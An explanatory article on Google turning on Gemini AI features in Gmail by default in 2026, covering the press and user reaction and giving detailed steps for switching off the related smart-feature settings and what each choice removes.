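# Gemini in Gmail: the reaction to AI features switched on by default, and how to turn them off

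## What did Google switch on in Gmail, and for whom?

On 8 January 2026, Google announced new Gmail features that run on Gemini, its family of AI models. They summarise long email threads, draft messages, suggest replies, answer questions about the contents of the inbox and pick out tasks in it. Some are free and others need a subscription. Google turned nearly all of them on by default (opt-out), so they run unless the user turns them off. The January launch covered only English-language Gmail in the United States. Over the rest of the year, Google extended several of the features to other countries and to work and school accounts.

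In *Gmail is entering the Gemini era*, the blog post announcing the change, Google explained it by saying that email volume was at an all-time high. Blake Barnes, the Google vice president in charge of Gmail, gave reporters another reason. He cited a company survey in which 85% of users said AI in Gmail was most helpful when it used their own content to tailor its responses (Munis, 2026, *Google takes first steps toward an AI product*). That figure doesn't measure how many users wanted any of the AI help switched on for them.

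### The features and what they cost

Google gave three of the features to everyone for free. The most visible is the thread summary. When a user opens an email with dozens of replies, Gemini condenses the exchange into a few key points, which Gmail shows at the top. Google calls this an AI Overview, after the AI answers at the top of its search results. The name causes some confusion because Google also uses it for answers to questions about the inbox. The Decoder's *Google brings Gemini AI to Gmail* noted at launch that, of the two, only the thread summaries were free.

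Help me write, previously a paid tool, drafts an email from a short instruction or reworks text the user has already typed. A New York Times explainer, republished in the Oman Observer as *AI in gmail. Here’s what to know* (2026), gave the example of asking for a letter to the power company about a high bill. Suggested Replies, the third free feature, replaced Smart Replies, an older Gmail function that offered ready-made answers. The new version uses the context of the conversation and imitates the user's writing style. In Google's example, an aunt asks whether to bring cake instead of pie to a family gathering, and Gmail offers a draft answer in the user's tone.

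Subscribers to Google AI Pro and Google AI Ultra, the company's paid AI plans (from $20 a month, according to the New York Times piece), got two more features. One let them type a question into the search bar, such as which plumber quoted for the bathroom last year, and get a written answer instead of a list of messages. Gmail cites the threads behind the answer, according to 9to5Google's *Google announces the future of Gmail with AI Inbox & new AI* (2026). The other, Proofread, underlines passages in a draft and suggests a better word, a simpler sentence, a corrected spelling or a shorter version.

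AI Inbox, the most ambitious of the six features, went only to what Google called trusted testers. It is a separate view, listed above the ordinary inbox in Gmail's side panel. One part suggests to-dos, such as paying a bill due tomorrow, and another groups topics to catch up on. Gemini selects these using the people the user emails often, the contacts list, and relationships inferred from the messages. When the New York Times reporter tried it during a week of marketing mail, it listed two tasks, answering a preschool about enrolment and filling in a paediatrician's questionnaire.

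### Which features act without a request

For someone who never wanted AI in their email, whether a feature appears unprompted matters more than what it costs. Thread summaries appear unprompted when the user opens a thread, according to Google's help page *Summarize an email thread with an AI Overview*. If the user minimises a summary, it stays collapsed above that thread. Suggested Replies also appear unprompted, at the bottom of a thread, according to Google's *Learn about Gemini features in Gmail*.

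Help me write produces text only after the user types an instruction. Users must also type a question to get an answer about their inbox, and Google's *Get an AI Overview in Gmail search* advises those who get no answer to try a more specific question. Proofread works only on the user's own drafts. In AI Inbox, Gemini picks the tasks and topics by itself, but users see them only if they open a separate view.

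The complaints that followed the launch are largely about this difference. Gemini's summary of a private conversation, which appears above the messages, is harder to ignore than a Help me write button, and Gemini has already processed the messages by the time the user sees it.

### What "on by default" meant

Google put the January features under smart features, its existing name for functions that use the content of a user's mail and files, without adding a new switch or asking users a new question. Google's list of these functions includes cards that track an order, automatic copying of flights from Gmail into Google's calendar, and Smart Compose, which suggests text as the user types. Users manage smart features through three settings. Only accounts that already had smart features on received the new tools as they arrived.

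So the setting that controlled parcel tracking and flight times also determined whether Gemini would summarise a user's mail, even if the user had chosen it years earlier or never consciously chosen it. In the United States smart features were usually on from the start, since Google lists only the European Economic Area (the European Union with Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), Japan, Switzerland and the United Kingdom as places where they are off by default. The New York Times explainer said that every feature except the unreleased AI Inbox was on by default, and that anyone who did not want them would have to opt out.

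The phrase means different things for different features, though. For Help me write, "on" means that a button is there. For thread summaries, it means that Gemini processes a conversation when someone opens it. For the paid tools, it means only that subscribers have nothing further to enable; people without a subscription did not get them.

### How many people the launch reached

In January, the changes were limited to the United States and to English, as CBS News' *Gmail now uses AI to help you write messages* and other outlets reported. Much of the coverage, however, linked the changes to the 3 billion people who use Gmail worldwide, a figure Google gave at the start of its announcement. People Matters' *Google rolls out Gemini AI features in Gmail, with opt-out by default*, for instance, incorrectly reported that the changes applied to a user base of more than three billion.

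Sources disagree on how many people use Gmail worldwide. SiliconANGLE's *Google’s Gmail is getting a Gemini-inspired overhaul* (2026), published on the day of the launch, gave about 1.8 billion users without citing a source. That figure appears to be old, since Fortune (2024) printed an estimate of 1.8 billion active accounts in March 2024. Google's own count rose from 1 billion active users in February 2016 to 1.5 billion in 2018, according to PhoneArena's *Gmail sends tweet to announce that it now has 1.5 billion active*. Google's figure of 3 billion by 2026 fits that growth reasonably well, so it is the better one to use. However, Google has not shown how it arrives at the number, and because some people hold more than one account, there may be fewer than 3 billion people using Gmail.

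Neither total is much help for the January launch, and Google gave no American figure in its announcement. The United States has about 340 million people, so even if all of them used Gmail, the launch would have reached little more than a tenth of 3 billion people. An old, undated Morning Consult poll reported by Statista found that 44% of people in the United States used Gmail more than any other email service. Applied to some 265 million adults, that share comes to a little under 120 million. This estimate leaves out people who keep Gmail as a second address, and it includes people who had turned smart features off or who use Gmail in another language. A rough guess for the first wave is between 100 million and 200 million people.

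### How the features spread

Gmail had automatic summaries before the January announcement. Google tried them first on paying customers, and it has generally released later features to subscribers or business testers before everyone else.

- **29 May 2025.** Until this date a user of the Gmail phone app had to tap "Summarize this email" to get a summary. With *New Gemini summary cards now available in the Gmail app* (2025), Google began to show summaries automatically, for paying accounts and emails in English.
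- **8 January 2026.** Google announced the six features and opened thread summaries, Help me write and Suggested Replies to free accounts in the United States.
- **19 February 2026.** Barnes (2026), in *More personalized and proactive assistance in Gmail coming to business customers*, offered business testers questions to the inbox, along with a version of Help me write that draws on past emails, chats and stored files.
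- **April 2026.** AI Inbox reached subscribers to AI Ultra in the United States, at $249.99 a month, as Ubergizmo (2026) reported. On 22 April Google (2026) extended inbox questions to eligible business and education plans.
- **19 May 2026.** Kim (2026), in *New ways to create and get things done in Google Workspace*, announced AI Inbox for the cheaper Plus and Pro plans, again in the United States.
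- **June 2026.** Thread summaries reached free accounts worldwide, in eight languages.
- **September 2026.** Google opened inbox questions to paying users worldwide who have Gmail set to English, according to the company notices that Releasebot's *Gmail Updates & Release Notes* (2026) collects. Personal accounts in the places where smart features start off remained excluded.
- **October 2026.** AI Inbox began to reach paying customers of Google Workspace, the company's suite of office apps for organisations, in the United States and in English.
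- **10 November 2026.** Google (2026) began giving thread summaries and the basic form of Help me write to all work and school accounts of people aged 18 or over.

The June step reached far more people than the January one, with much less publicity. Android Authority's *Gmail's AI summaries are live for everyone* (2026) infers the rollout from two observations: the reporter, who lives in India, noticed summaries on a few threads in a free account, and Google had edited a help page to list free accounts globally. The eight languages are English, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish.

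eWeek's *Google Rolls Out Gmail ‘AI Summaries’ to 1B+ Users Worldwide* (2026) used those languages and Google's total of 3 billion to estimate that the summaries could be relevant to roughly 1.5 billion users. The article doesn't show how it calculated this, and it says that account settings and the language of each thread will affect the number. The settings probably reduce it considerably, because most people who speak German, Italian or Japanese live in countries where smart features are off by default, and they see no summaries until they turn the features on. The number of people who got summaries without doing anything must therefore be smaller than eWeek's figure, but nobody has published a count.

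By early December 2026, people with free accounts could get summaries and basic drafting help almost anywhere, but tools that search or organise the whole inbox still cost money. Mehta (2026), in *More Gmail users can now use Gemini to skim through work emails*, confirmed in October that personal accounts need a subscription for AI Inbox and for Gmail Live, a newer feature that answers spoken questions about the inbox. The table shows availability in January and the latest known availability, which for Suggested Replies and Proofread is what Google listed in May.

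| Feature | Acts without a request? | January 2026 (US, English only) | Latest availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thread summaries | Yes | Everyone | Free accounts worldwide in eight languages; all work and school accounts, for users aged 18 or over |
| Suggested Replies | Yes | Everyone | Free accounts in the US; paid plans worldwide; English only |
| Help me write | No | Everyone | Free, work and school accounts, for users aged 18 or over; the version that draws on a user's own mail and files needs a paid plan |
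| Questions to the inbox | No | AI Pro and Ultra subscribers | Paid plans worldwide, in English, except personal accounts in the European Economic Area, Japan, Switzerland and the UK |
| Proofread | Only on the user's own drafts | AI Pro and Ultra subscribers | AI Plus, Pro and Ultra subscribers and eligible Workspace plans, in English |
| AI Inbox | Only inside its own view | Selected testers | AI Plus, Pro and Ultra subscribers and paid Workspace plans, in the US and in English |

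## How did the press and users respond?

Most reporters covered the January launch from the same blog post and press call, but some mocked the features, some explained how to turn them off, and others were keen to try them. Most users who commented publicly objected, though not all to the same thing. Complaints continued through the year, and in September Lauren Weinstein, who runs a privacy mailing list, blamed confusing pop-ups rather than the default.

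### "Whether you like it or not"

The full headline of T3's *Gmail just got an era-defining Gemini update* ends with "whether you like it or not", one of the angriest-sounding phrases of the launch, but the article itself is friendly. Britta O'Boyle, the freelance technology journalist who wrote it, had 500 emails to clear three days after last clearing them, and thought the update could take over some of the work. The only catch O'Boyle mentioned was that inbox questions and Proofread need a subscription. O'Boyle didn't mention that features were on by default or how to turn them off. Editors often write the headlines on news sites, so the phrase may not be O'Boyle's.

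The phrase is a fair description of how the features arrived, since Google did not ask American users first. It is wrong if it means that users were stuck with them, because turning smart features off removes the summaries and suggested replies, though it also removes some older functions. The phrase also didn't apply to most Gmail users, because nothing changed outside the United States in January.

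### Mockery and distrust

The Register's *Google pushing Gemini into Gmail, but you can turn it off* opened by sarcastically asking readers whether they loved Google's AI Overviews, since these were now in their inboxes. Its first few lines also told readers that the features would be on by default and that they could disable them, which T3 did not do.

TechSpot called the launch news "that not everyone will welcome" and joked that Google must think Gmail doesn't have enough generative AI. It was most worried about AI Inbox, which it described as another algorithm deciding what people should and shouldn't see. That overstates what the feature does, because AI Inbox is a separate view and the ordinary inbox is still there. TechSpot also understated how much was on by default, writing that "a few" features would be on when nearly all of them were. It reported that people were already raising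 privacy concerns, without naming any of them.

Nicole Kobie made a fuller case in ITPro's *Google is overhauling Gmail with new Gemini AI features*. Kobie recalled that AI Overviews in Google's web search had told people in 2024 to glue cheese to pizza and to eat rocks, and that more recent reports had found misleading health advice in them. Generative AI still makes mistakes, Kobie wrote, and that becomes a problem when companies add AI features to tools "without users requesting or desiring them". Mistakes can matter more in a summary that appears unprompted, because a busy person may read it first without having decided to rely on it.

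The pizza example is weak evidence about Gmail, though, because web search draws on the whole internet, including jokes, while a thread summary draws on the messages in one conversation. Kobie reported no test of the Gmail version. Kobie also worried that AI could end up both writing and answering emails, with people doing little more than glancing and tapping a button. According to its full headline, ITPro's article shows readers how to turn the features off, but it has only a line pointing them to the settings. Google had not answered ITPro's request for details by publication.

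Two other pieces had a similar tone. Gizmodo's *Google Just Stuffed a Bunch of New AI Into Your Gmail* conceded that many of the tools sounded useful, but described them as another case of AI creeping, "or being pushed, into every aspect of life". *Once again, Google threatens the 3 billion (!) Gmail users with AI*, a post on the blog Manual do Usuário, went much further and advised everyone to disable all of Gmail's AI features as a "prophylactic measure". It also wrongly said that only Americans on expensive AI plans were getting the new Gmail, when Google had made three of the features free.

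### Instructions for opting out

The most widely copied article came from KREM 2, a television station in Spokane, Washington. Published on 9 January, it explained how to turn the features off and warned that doing so would also remove older functions such as spell check. Ground News' *Gmail's new Gemini AI features can be turned off* (2026), a page on a site that groups reports of the same event, listed 14 articles, 13 of which were reposts of KREM's. Copies such as Columbia Scanner's *Gmail's new Gemini AI features can be turned off* (2026) kept the headline and the opening line. The story therefore reached many local audiences, but because it was one newsroom's work, the number of outlets that carried it is little evidence of how many reporters looked into the matter.

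Ground News also put an AI-written summary above its list. According to that summary, the features were on by default for over 3 billion Gmail users. In its opening line, KREM had reported only that over 3 billion people use the app. The error is small, but errors of this kind had already made other critics wary of AI summaries.

Instructions also appeared in countries that did not have the features yet. The Malaysian site Lowyat.NET published *Google Brings Gemini AI Into Gmail, But You Can Turn It Off* (Kamel, 2026) on 9 January.

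A guide from Proton warrants more caution. The company sells Proton Mail, a competitor to Gmail, and right after the opt-out steps it suggested switching to Proton Mail as the way to be "completely sure" that Google would not turn AI features back on. In January the guide claimed that many people had been "scrambling to disable Gemini in Gmail", but it gave no figure or source. It also listed "AI inbox filters" among the features Google had rolled out by default, although only testers chosen by Google had AI Inbox at the time.

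### Curiosity and praise

Fast Company's *Gmail's new inbox is the ultimate gateway drug to AI* (2026) called the ability to ask questions about one's inbox the biggest and most exciting part of the update. The title refers to Gmail's early years, when generous free storage drew people in and Google's other products followed. The magazine wrote that Google was now betting that email would sell people on AI as well. The article covered opting out in one bracketed sentence.

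A day later, Fast Company's South African edition (2026) praised the design of AI Inbox. Each to-do, such as sending a dog's vaccination records to its daycare, looks much like an email, so the format is familiar. The magazine called it at least Gmail's third attempt to help users manage inbox clutter. It saw a need for such help, citing Yahoo's claim that the average person gets dozens of emails a day and acts on fewer than five.

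Munis, writing for Fortune, relied on Google's press call and numbers. The article cited internal Google data showing that 70% of business users who tried Help me write in Gmail or Google Docs accepted Gemini's suggestion. That figure covers only people who chose to use the tool, so it doesn't measure how people feel about features they didn't choose. Munis didn't mention that the features were on by default or that users could opt out.

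Others were favourable for different reasons. M.G. Siegler argued on Spyglass that Google might finally have the right tools for the email problem, and noted that Gmail's automatic completion and correction were probably among the first AI many people used. Payne (2026) praised the changes enthusiastically in *Gmail's Gemini makeover looks absolutely amazing*. Liedtke, reporting for the Associated Press, used the less comfortable word "implanted" to describe AI's addition to Gmail, but also thought the launch could be pivotal for the service.

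Harper (2026), in *Billions Of Gmail Users Have A Decision To Make*, was mildly in favour of the features, which looked useful rather than "more unwelcome AI bloat" as long as Google's commitment to choice and privacy was more than surface-level. Harper also noted that Gmail had been scanning messages for keywords to sort them into categories well before Gemini.

Reporters at two national newspapers took a little longer and tried the features themselves. The New York Times (2026) published its guide on 15 January. The Wall Street Journal (2026) followed on 18 January with impressions of AI Inbox, under a headline about someone with more than 16,000 unread emails. These articles are more useful to an undecided reader than the launch-day coverage, most of which repeated Google's own examples, often the one about a plumber who quoted for a bathroom.

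The friendlier the piece, the less likely it was to mention the default. The table compares seven of them.

| Coverage | Tone | Mentions that the features are on by default | Mentions that users can turn them off |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Register | Mocking | Yes | Yes |
| TechSpot | Hostile | Yes, for "a few" features | Yes |
| ITPro | Distrustful | No, but objects to AI that users did not request | Yes |
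| KREM 2, as listed by Ground News | Practical | Yes | Yes |
| Harper | Mildly favourable | No | Yes |
| Munis | Favourable | No | No |
| T3 | Favourable, apart from the headline | No | No |

### What users objected to

The user comments below are all from 2026. Google began showing automatic summaries to paying customers in May 2025, and complaints from that year predate the January 2026 launch.

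Several of these responses come from a long public thread about Proton's guide. Many commenters had already left Gmail for a smaller provider or ran their own email, so they are a poor sample of Gmail's users. Their comments still show what the objections were.

The lack of consent bothered people who had nothing against AI as such. The writer of one comment in the thread, which had 71 votes in favour and one against, didn't mind companies offering AI, especially where it was useful, but objected to having it forced on them where they didn't want it. Choice also came up in a side argument about Proton's own AI assistant, Lumo. One participant asked why an email company needed a chatbot, and others answered that Lumo is a separate product which nobody has to open. Kobie also complained about AI that users never requested.

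Some people did not want AI help with their email. In a comment on 8 January 2026 under Chipp.in's *Gmail is getting a full dose of Gemini AI* (2026), Tom Hawack wrote of using AI only in AI tools and "certainly not in email". Hawack used a chatbot to look up specific facts but preferred to do the thinking alone.

After 11 years with Google's tools, Doug Belshaw acted on the same feeling and moved a consultancy business to Proton. *How and why I've migrated from from Google to Proton* gives the January announcement as the immediate reason, quoting Google's promise of a "personal, proactive inbox assistant" and replying, "No thanks." But Belshaw had used Proton for personal email for years and had written before about the difficulty of getting away from American technology companies, so Gemini was only part of the reason for the move.

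IBTimes UK asked in the headline of *Google's Gemini AI Enters Gmail* (2026) whether someone was now reading people's private emails. In *Google Unveils Ambitious Gmail Overhaul, And It's All About AI*, BGR reported that Blake Barnes, Gmail's head of product, switched from a personal account to a demo one while demonstrating AI Inbox on a press call, and told reporters he wasn't quite ready to share his own AI Inbox with the world. BGR suggested that most users might feel the same about sharing their email with an AI. The comparison is a bit unfair, since Barnes was keeping his mail from the journalists, not from Gemini. BGR asked Google better questions about what happens to the data Gemini collects from emails, how long Google keeps it, and whether any person sees it. Google denied a related claim, also circulating, that it trains Gemini on people's mail.

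Others did not trust the output. Manual do Usuário wrote that a smart inbox would be tempting if AI models could summarise correctly, but that they can't. The blog gave no example from Gmail, and its claim is much stronger than Kobie's, which was only that nobody can guarantee accuracy. In the thread, one programmer described asking Lumo to write code from documentation and having to correct nine mistakes. Writing code is harder than summarising emails, and Lumo is a different company's model, but experiences like this evidently shape what people expect from the next AI feature they use.

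Some participants doubted that the off switch worked. One had turned everything off long before, checked again, and still saw Gemini in Gmail. Another reported that the inbox widget on their phone had stopped showing any mail after they opted out. Others assumed that Google would keep processing their messages whatever they chose, and pointed to a penalty Google had received for collecting data from people who had turned tracking off. None of them showed that Gmail ignores its settings, but their distrust helps explain why having a setting did not reassure everyone.

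### Was the protest consistent?

A few people in the thread saw no point in turning Gemini off. One argued that Google has scanned Gmail messages by machine for years, so users who accept this have no reason to turn Gemini off, and turning it off won't help those who don't. The person they were arguing with agreed, and concluded that the real problem was using Gmail at all. Another asked why it should matter whether Gemini or Google's advertising network was scanning the mail.

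This addresses the concern of people who object only to Google's access to their messages, but it does much less to answer other objections. A person can be content for software to filter spam and still not want a machine-written paragraph above a message from their sister. They might find it distracting or worry that it is wrong. Turning the feature off solves both problems, even if Google's servers handle the mail exactly as before.

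One participant dismissed Proton's guide as an advertisement. Another pointed out that many Proton customers still keep an old Gmail address and can use the steps. Both motives are plausible, and neither affects whether the instructions work.

Some people in the thread also defended AI tools. One praised language models for finding things that are hard to find with ordinary search, which is close to what Google was promoting with inbox questions. But the most favorable comments about Gmail's new features came from columnists and reviewers, who are paid to try new products and may enjoy it more than most people do.

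### Google's reply

Google responded to the complaints by saying that people could opt out of the features. Harper reported that the company said this on X and told HuffPost that it was not using people's emails to train Gemini. BGR also reported after the press call that the features were optional.

The reply addresses the claim that users were stuck with the features, but not Kobie's objection to AI that users never requested. Google still switched the features on first and left people to find out and object, so a user who missed the news would not have known there was anything to refuse.

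In a March interview with Fortune (2026), Barnes explained more fully how Google sees its users. Some are "cutting-edge AI adopters", willing to take a fair amount of risk for something new. A large group is more cautious and has not yet decided what relationship it wants with AI. Fortune also described the suggested replies as a choice, because the user decides whether to send, edit or ignore each draft. Users do have that choice, but only after Gemini has processed the message and written the draft. The critics wanted to choose before that, and the difference probably matters most to the cautious group.

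On 7 April, Google addressed privacy in *Here's how we built Gmail to keep your data secure and private* (2026), calling it "understandable" that people had questions. The company said that Gemini "only processes what you ask for, then leaves your inbox", and referred to "any access you grant" to it. This description fits Help me write but fits thread summaries poorly, since they appear unprompted and the only "grant" involved may be a setting that was on from the start.

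### The complaints after January

The press returned to the subject each time Google extended the features. In *Gmail's AI Summaries Highlight A Growing Problem With Google's Gemini Expansion*, published in June as summaries reached free accounts worldwide, Hawkins (2026) objected to the bundling of Gemini features and called the choice "all or nothing" for anyone who wanted Gemini in Google Docs and Sheets but not in Gmail.

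On 2 November, Hively (2026), in *Gemini could be poking through your emails*, gave Engadget's readers a guide to stopping Gemini from doing so, this time because of a newer option to connect Gmail with Google Search. Ellis (2026) published another guide, *How to turn off Gemini in Gmail*, on 17 November, a week after Google began giving summaries to all adult work and school users. Like KREM in January, Ellis told readers that they could disable Gemini but would lose other things by doing so. By November, Proton had also expanded its own guide, adding a paragraph on the loss of spell check and long instructions for other Google data settings. After ten months, editors evidently still expected people to want this advice, though the guides are only indirect evidence of how many did.

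In *Google's utterly evil Gemini spying on Gmail users*, posted to the PRIVACY Forum mailing list on 3 September 2026, Weinstein (2026) described hearing repeatedly from people who had found Gemini running in their Gmail. They insisted that they had never turned it on, and they did not know how to turn it off. Weinstein blamed the pop-ups Google used to launch the feature, which were several pages long and blocked the screen until the user responded. Weinstein wrote that the wording was so confusing that people gave permission by accident while trying to dismiss the pop-ups, and that most probably did not realise the pop-ups concerned AI and their email.

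In January, reporters wrote that Google had turned the features on without asking, whereas Weinstein later accused it of asking in a way that led people to agree without meaning to. Both accounts could be true for different users. Google had no need to ask people who already had smart features on, but it would need agreement from those who had them off because of their country or an earlier choice, and a pop-up is an obvious way to ask for it.

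Weinstein did not specify which accounts or countries were involved, how many people had written in, or how the pop-ups were worded. The users' messages can't settle the matter, because an American whose smart features had been on since they opened the account would also truthfully say they never turned Gemini on. A dated screenshot of the pop-up, from an account that previously had smart features off, would be much stronger evidence.

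If Weinstein is right, to satisfy the critics Google would have had to ask users first, in words they understood, and make "no" as easy to find as "yes".

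## How do you turn Gemini off, and what else goes with it?

Gmail has no switch that removes only Gemini. A user can stop the thread summaries by turning off either of two settings, but each also controls older functions. Turning off "Smart features in Gmail, Chat, and Meet" removes the inbox tabs and parcel tracking. Turning off "Smart features in Google Workspace" keeps those, but flights no longer appear in Google Calendar automatically, and Gemini stops working in Google Docs, Sheets and Drive. People who only want to stop the summaries will probably miss less if they turn off the Workspace setting.

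### The three settings

Google describes three settings on its main help page for smart features. They differ in which data Google may use and where it may use it. The examples below come from the fuller lists Google publishes for administrators of work and school accounts.

| Setting | Data Google may use | Where Google may use it | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail setting ("Smart features in Gmail, Chat, and Meet") | Content and activity in Gmail, Chat (messaging) and Meet (video calls) | In the same three apps | Primary, Social and Promotions tabs; Smart Compose; Smart Reply; cards above emails about travel and parcels |
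| Workspace setting ("Smart features in Google Workspace") | Content and activity in all the office apps, including Gmail, Calendar and Drive | Across the office apps | Flights and invitations from Gmail in Calendar; personalised search in Drive; Gemini's summaries, drafts and answers |
| Other-products setting ("Smart features in other Google products") | Content and activity in all the office apps | In Google products outside the office apps | Restaurant reservations in Maps; tickets and loyalty cards in Wallet; personalised answers in the Gemini app and Google Search |

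Despite its name, the Workspace setting also exists in personal accounts. This puzzled one participant in the TidBITS forum thread *Gmail's "help me write"* who had only personal accounts and had never seen a need for Google Workspace.

Some features need two of the three settings turned on at once, even though Google says the settings work independently and changing one leaves the others as they were. Thread summaries require both the Gmail setting and the Workspace setting, according to the August 2026 version of Google's help page *Catch up on email threads with AI Overview conversation summaries*. Google gives the same condition for written answers to questions about the inbox, so turning off either setting should stop both features.

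The Other-products setting doesn't affect what Gemini does inside Gmail. It also doesn't stop users from sharing the same information another way, such as by giving the Gemini app a screenshot of an email they want help with.

Older guides describe two settings instead of three. In *Updated smart feature settings give users increased choice and control*, Kim (2025) announced on 7 January 2025 that Google was splitting an existing control in two. One new setting covered Google's Workspace office apps and the other covered products such as Maps and Wallet, so a person could now have flights added to Calendar without letting Maps show restaurant bookings. Kim, the Google vice president in charge of Workspace products, wrote that the control for Gmail, Chat and Meet would stay as it was. By February, Google was telling administrators that the new Workspace setting covered generative AI, such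 as Help me write in Docs.

### Turning the settings off on a computer

All three settings are in the same part of Gmail, but on two different menus. To turn off the Gmail setting:

1. Open Gmail in a browser, click the gear icon at the top right, then click "See all settings".
2. In the "General" tab, scroll down to "Smart features".
3. Untick "Turn on smart features in Gmail, Chat, and Meet".
4. In the box that appears, choose "Turn off and reload".

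To turn off the Workspace setting, the Other-products setting or both:

1. Open the same "General" tab and scroll down to "Google Workspace smart features".
2. Click "Manage Workspace smart feature settings".
3. Turn off "Smart features in Google Workspace", "Smart features in other Google products" or both.
4. Click "Save", then reload the page.

Someone who wants all three off has to go through both lists. Gmail reloads after the first change, so they will need to reopen the settings before making the second. Users can also change the Workspace and Other-products settings from the menus in Calendar, Chat, Drive and Meet.

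These steps don't remove Gemini from every Google product. Kenney (2026) notes in *How To Turn Off Gemini In Gmail In Your Google Account* that Chrome and Google Photos have separate Gemini settings.

### Turning them off on a phone

To turn off the Gmail setting in the app, Ellis opened the three-line menu, tapped "Settings", chose an account and unticked "Smart features". Ellis started from the same menu and account to reach the Workspace setting.

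The labels vary between phones. In *How to Turn Off AI in Gmail*, a guide on a VPN company's site, Zacks (2026) directed iPhone users to a "Data privacy" menu containing the Workspace and Other-products settings. Zacks also wrote that unticking "Smart features" on Android turns off the Workspace features as well, which doesn't fit Google's statement that the settings are independent. Zacks may have seen Gemini disappear and concluded that both settings had changed, when turning off one is enough to stop the summaries. The settings are best checked in a browser, which Kenney also recommended as the best place to change them.

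Google says that changes to smart features apply on every device and in every app where the user is signed in to the account. But it warns on the same help page that some changes made on a computer don't show up in the mobile app. Updating the app or checking the setting on the phone may help.

A change to one account doesn't carry over to another, so someone with two Gmail addresses needs to go through the steps twice. The phone app can show several accounts together, and Zacks warned that a feature may still be visible because another signed-in account has it turned on. On work and school accounts, administrators can set defaults and block some features.

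### What survives each choice

The table shows which features a person with a personal account keeps, assuming they started with all of them. "Probably" marks an answer inferred from Google's lists or scattered reports, because no clear statement from Google or dated test settles it. The Other-products setting doesn't affect any of these eight features, so it can be on or off in the two middle columns.

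| Feature | Everything on | Only the Gmail setting off | Only the Workspace setting off | All three off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thread summaries | Yes | No | No | No |
| Help me write | Yes | Probably not, though a button may remain | Probably not, though a button may remain | No, though a button may remain |
| Gemini icon | Yes | Remains but returns an error | May remain and ask the user to turn features back on | Probably remains |
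| Inbox tabs | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Smart Compose | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Spelling checks | Yes | Unclear | Probably | Unclear |
| Package tracking | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Calendar events from Gmail | Yes | Yes | No | No |

**Thread summaries.** Turning off either the Workspace setting or the Gmail setting stops the summaries. Guides disagree about which one to turn off, partly because Google's instructions changed. In April 2026, Google's help page listed only the Workspace setting. By August it listed both settings as requirements for summaries, and Alamo (2026), in *Gmail Turned On AI for Your Whole Team. Decide Where It Stays*, quoted the same requirement on 18 November. Ellis turned off only the Gmail setting that month and no longer got thread summaries or written answers to searches.

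**Help me write** probably needs both the Gmail and Workspace settings on, as the summaries do, but Google hasn't said so directly. Its help page for the tool doesn't list smart features as a requirement. In a notice from March 2025, however, Google (2025) required users to have "smart features and personalization" on, and in its notice of 10 November 2026 it offered the tool to people with smart features in Gmail enabled. Google also lists drafting with Gemini under the Workspace setting, and warns that people who turn off smart features to avoid summaries will lose AI-assisted writing too.

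You can't reliably tell from the button whether the tool works. With the smart options off, a participant in the TidBITS thread still saw "help me write" banners, although these were "less aggressive and easier to ignore".

Spelling checks are the hardest feature in the table to tie to one setting. Brinkmann (2025), in *Gemini in Gmail may have been enabled by default*, listed spelling, grammar and automatic correction under the Gmail setting, and TechSpot also put spell check there. Engadget's *How to de-Gemini your Google apps* warned that completely disabling smart features in Workspace removes spelling and grammar corrections.

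Google doesn't list spelling under either setting. Google's *Fix spelling & grammar as you type in Gmail* describes separate switches for the three tools and doesn't mention smart features. Google also says that some features with individual switches stay available after the Gmail setting is turned off. But Smart Compose has its own switch and still needs the Gmail setting, so a separate switch is weak evidence that the spelling tools would stay available.

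A participant in the TidBITS thread reported that with Gmail's smart options off, spelling checks still worked but grammar checks did not. The spelling checks may have come from the browser, since most browsers have a checker that underlines mistakes in much the same way. Brinkmann mentioned the browser's checker as a replacement for anyone who loses Gmail's. To find out which checker is working, a user could turn off the browser's and type a misspelled word into a draft, once with the smart options on and once with them off.

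If you turn off only the Workspace setting, Gmail will probably still check spelling. Engadget recommended doing this to people who want to keep Gmail's other functions, and it listed spelling among the features of the Gmail setting.

**Spam filtering.** Google's lists don't support TechSpot's claim that the Gmail setting also controls spam filters, which would make opting out much riskier. The lists include sorting mail into tabs, which is a separate function, and Zacks noted that Google doesn't list spam or malware detection among the losses. Without tabs, promotional emails arrive in the main inbox, so it may look as if more spam is getting through.

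### Example: no summaries, but the Promotions tab stays

Someone who dislikes the summaries but relies on the Promotions tab can turn off the summaries and keep the tab, because the tab depends only on the Gmail setting, while the summaries depend on both that and the Workspace setting. They can leave "Turn on smart features in Gmail, Chat, and Meet" ticked, open "Manage Workspace smart feature settings", turn off "Smart features in Google Workspace" and save. To check that it worked, they can reload Gmail and open a long thread that had a summary before.

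Engadget gives essentially the same advice, but also recommends turning off the Other-products setting. You don't need to do this to remove the summaries. It's worth doing for someone who doesn't want Google to use their mail in Maps, Wallet or Search, but a person who likes seeing a dinner reservation on the map can leave the setting on.

This person keeps all the tabs, Smart Compose and the cards that track parcels. They lose:

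- flights and invitations that Google copies from Gmail into Calendar;
- personalised search suggestions in Drive;
- Gemini in Docs, Sheets, Drive and the other office apps;
- Google's recommendations of features to try, which few people are likely to miss.

In June, Android Authority recommended turning off the same setting and noted that this also cuts Gemini's access to Google Tasks, so the user can no longer set reminders by talking to Gemini. For someone who doesn't use Gemini, the calendar events are probably the main loss, and they can still add a flight to Calendar by hand.

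Suggested Replies might stay on after this choice, because Google still lists its predecessor, Smart Reply, under the Gmail setting and doesn't list the newer feature. If drafted replies keep appearing at the bottom of threads, the first thing to try is Smart Reply's own switch.

Someone who writes in Docs with Gemini every day but doesn't want summaries in Gmail can turn off the Gmail setting and leave the Workspace setting on. According to Google, Gemini then stays available in Docs and Sheets, and flights still appear in Calendar. Turning off the Gmail setting also removes the inbox tabs, Smart Compose and parcel tracking.

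A person who wants the Promotions tab and automatic calendar events needs both settings on, but Gemini then summarises their threads. They can only minimise the summaries, one thread at a time.

### Features with their own switches

Some smaller features have individual switches in Gmail's "General" tab. They are useful to people who leave the Gmail setting on for the sake of the tabs but dislike, say, having Gmail finish their sentences. Engadget lists nine:

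- **Grammar**, **Spelling** and **Autocorrect**, which check or correct text as the user types.
- **Smart Compose**, which suggests the next words.
- **Smart Compose personalization**, which adapts those suggestions to the user's writing style.
- **Nudges**, which bring up messages the user may have forgotten to answer or follow up.
- **Smart Reply**, which offers ready-made answers.
- **Package tracking**, which shows delivery updates in Gmail.
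- **Desktop notifications**, which announce new mail on the computer.

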